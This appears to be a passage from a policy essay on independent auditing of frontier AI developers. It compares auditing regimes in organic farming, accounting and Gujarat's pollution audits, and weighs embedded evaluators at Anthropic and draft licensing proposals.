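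A large certifier with plenty of other business may still be too lenient with one client, as has happened in accounting. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The partners who handled Enron depended on the client even though the firm as a whole did not, and more than half of the fees were for services other than the audit.

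Small numbers also make it hard to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. The stricter of the two organic control bodies compared earlier suspended or withdrew 5.26 certificates per 1,000 clients in 2009. At that rate, an AI auditor with three clients would suspend or withdraw a certificate about once in 63 years, so ten years without doing so would be almost no evidence of whether the auditor was strict or lenient.

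Officials would also struggle to close a bad auditing firm, because three developers would suddenly need a new auditor and the three remaining firms might lack the staff to take them on.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The closest thing to a full inspection of a frontier developer began in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. Anthropic adopted the proposal without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators are supposed to report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The essay cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

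Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had held early talks with Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

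METR soon used that freedom. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that second conclusion.

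METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

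Anthropic's reason is sensible, especially if faster progress is itself the danger. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most like to follow its reasoning. A dairy farmer's inspection file is confidential too, but in that case a public authority can open the file and check whether the control body judged it correctly.

Before the arrangement started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

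METR's public disagreement with Anthropic weakens the first of these objections but not the last. A bank supervisor has a statutory right to enter, so a bank that refused entry would break the law. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could complain in public and leave.

Funding is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic's, so it has mixed interests like Andersen's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may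 see or how they should report it.

### A copy of the organic chain

ISO/IEC 42001 already has all three layers of the organic system, because national accreditation bodies check the private firms that certify companies against it. In 2025, ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), according to CEPA.

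ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general rules for certifying management systems and adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors need to know about the technology. Some certificates are older than these requirements. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, months before ISO and the IEC published the standard.

An organic control body works under a different general standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which covers the certification of products and processes. A BSI auditor checks only how a company manages its AI work and doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe to release. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude. No public authority has to audit BSI's AI work every year, though one would have to if BSI certified organic farms in the EU. A company that loses its AI certificate can also keep selling its models.

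The case of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse shows how much this kind of certification can miss. For years the company filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system and visited regularly, but the company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong.

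Auditors need something to check against, so more auditors would not solve this alone. In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, asked experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices how certification had developed there. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and testing methods. Organic farming fits that pattern, since farmers had agreed on most of the crop rules before anyone seriously inspected their farms. CDEI still advised starting early on certification, so that standards writers and future certifiers can adjust to each other.

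### Four designs

The table compares four proposals from researchers and legislators for a fuller system: Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, independent verification organisations licensed by a state, Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, and Thomas's proposed industry body, modelled on FINRA.

| | Assurance levels | Verification organisations | Regulatory markets | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
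| Who licenses | An accreditation programme, with an "auditor of auditors" above it | A state commission | The government | A federal agency recognises and supervises the body |
| Who pays | Usually the developer, for now | Presumably the developer that wants the seal | The developer, which must buy the service | All members, through fees |
| What the auditor sees | More at each level | Whatever its own criteria call for | Whatever the contract and the government's rules provide | Whatever the body's rules make members show |
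| What follows a failure | Customers, insurers or officials decide | The developer loses the seal, and any legal protection that came with it | In one version, the developer may not release the model | Fines, suspension of the model or a ban on the company |

Outsiders can judge how far to trust an audit by its assurance level. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for frontier AI in general, but want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole organisation. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first.

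To protect secrets, a company could show some documents only to part of the audit team, on its own premises, or use an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to hand over. Its board would get the full report, and the public a shorter one. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. They would also have to wait before joining a company they had audited, as would company employees before joining its auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor.

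The "auditor of auditors" would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. It would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It corresponds to the third layer of the organic system but would have more power than an ordinary accreditor. The design is weaker in dealing with developers that fail, because an audit only informs other people's decisions unless a law or contract attaches a penalty to the result.

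California's SB 813, still pending when Thomas discussed it in April 2026, would create a commission to license private verification organisations. Supporters of such schemes want government to set the goals and the verifiers to write the technical criteria and keep them up to date. A developer could volunteer for verification and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier would lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry.

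The legal protection gives developers a stronger reason to join than a seal alone would. It also makes a lenient verifier more damaging, because someone harmed by a wrongly approved model might find it harder to win compensation. As with other voluntary labels, the developers that most need checking can choose not to join.

Under a related proposal, the government could withdraw approval from a whole private governing body after one member's serious lapse, and every member would lose its protection. Organic grower groups, whose members share one certificate, already work this way. Thomas objects that this threat creates only weak pressure in a body with few members, which a frontier AI body would probably be.

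**Regulatory markets.** Clark and Hadfield expect that private regulators competing to meet the government's goals would attract money and talent that public agencies lack, and would develop better methods. But a private regulator could also compete by being easy to satisfy. Clark and Hadfield take this danger seriously and discuss two failures: the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and the 737 MAX, for which Boeing did much of the certification work itself. They consider private certifiers of medical devices a more hopeful case, although the breast implants are a reason for caution there too.

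Thomas has a more practical objection. If the government sets only the required results, it can't know whether the private regulators' findings are valid without running its own tests, which duplicates their work. Spot checks would limit this duplication if there were thousands of firms, but with a dozen developers and failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests, the government might end up repeating most of the work.

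Under an industry body, a developer can't choose among competing auditors. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to submit further test results before release. If it released the model without submitting them, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency might go to court.

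Fees from members would let the body pay market salaries, which government agencies usually can't. FINRA spends about $1.3 billion a year. Twelve AI developers could match that by paying about $108 million each, which is far more than a brokerage firm pays but which the largest developers could afford. Even if the fees were pooled, the body would depend on very few payers, and permanently banning one of twelve equal members would cut its budget by 8%. Staff lent by the companies would also help write the audit rules, so the people who know the models best would be setting tests for their own employers.

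### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories choose their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants and left about half of them under the old system. For the others, they changed several things together:

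1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings lay just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to using different auditors.

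Plants with the reformed audits also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment a rule.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

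Central payment of auditors would carry over best to AI. A government agency could collect a fee from each developer and pay the auditors, which is close to the pooled funding Anthropic says it would prefer. This would cost no more than the present arrangement, and developers could not reward an easy audit with a larger fee.

Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Any qualified engineer could measure smoke in Gujarat, but SecureBio's biologists can't replace computer security specialists. With four auditors, each would also have a one-in-four chance of being assigned the same developer again the next year, and an auditor's staff might hope for a job at the developer. Random assignment would still stop developers from dismissing an auditor after an unfavorable report, which is probably its main benefit.

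Back-checks would work for some parts of an audit. A second team could rerun a jailbreak test, or check the same access records for people who should not have opened a model's weights. With only a dozen developers, it could check all of them instead of a sample. Other parts depend more on judgment. The engineers in Gujarat had a physical quantity to measure and a legal limit to compare it with, but METR and Anthropic saw much of the same evidence and still differed on whether a model had crossed a threshold. A third team could agree with either of them without proving that the other had been dishonest.

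Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish plants that exceeded the limit, and even close them. An honest audit in Illinois might not change anything if the company's own framework permits a large risk.

### The dispute over licensing evaluators

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it reflected the company's proposals (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The draft would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and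 that an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills called for outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to have a licence, so they could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

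The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set such standards later, while overriding state laws on the subject. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, argued that a law displacing state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

An evaluator's bad report would not have stopped a model either. The Commerce Department would have had to make its own case to a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluator. An organic control body can withhold a certificate without going to court, though it decides only whether a farmer may use the word "organic". Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator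 were weak, officials would have little evidence to take to court.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws and make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. On blocking models, he argued that courts should apply a meaningful test because officials could abuse such a large power, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody uses the power. Anthropic had some reason to worry about abuse, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models that June without a published standard.

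There is also a reasonable case for starting with registration alone. A demanding licence might leave only two or three eligible evaluators in the country, each almost impossible to replace. Officials would have to define a competent audit before anyone had much experience of one. A government that licenses evaluators could also refuse those whose findings it disliked.

These arguments support a provisional licence better than they support having no licence. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose has several tiers and separate endorsements for specialists, so a small biosecurity group could qualify for biosecurity work without expertise in computer security. To guard against political interference, an independent board could issue the licences, with a right of appeal. Anthropic already wants the evaluators it chooses to have expertise in frontier models and to hold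 no shares in the company they evaluate, and Congress could have started from those criteria.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. Such a law would give evaluators the legal basis that METR lacks, but it would still have to settle who selects them. The regulator in Gujarat had approved the auditors who invented their readings, so a licence did not keep them honest. Banning fees that depend on the result would not be enough either, because an auditor paid a fixed fee this year can still lose the contract next year. Under the October draft, the developer would have kept the choice of auditor.
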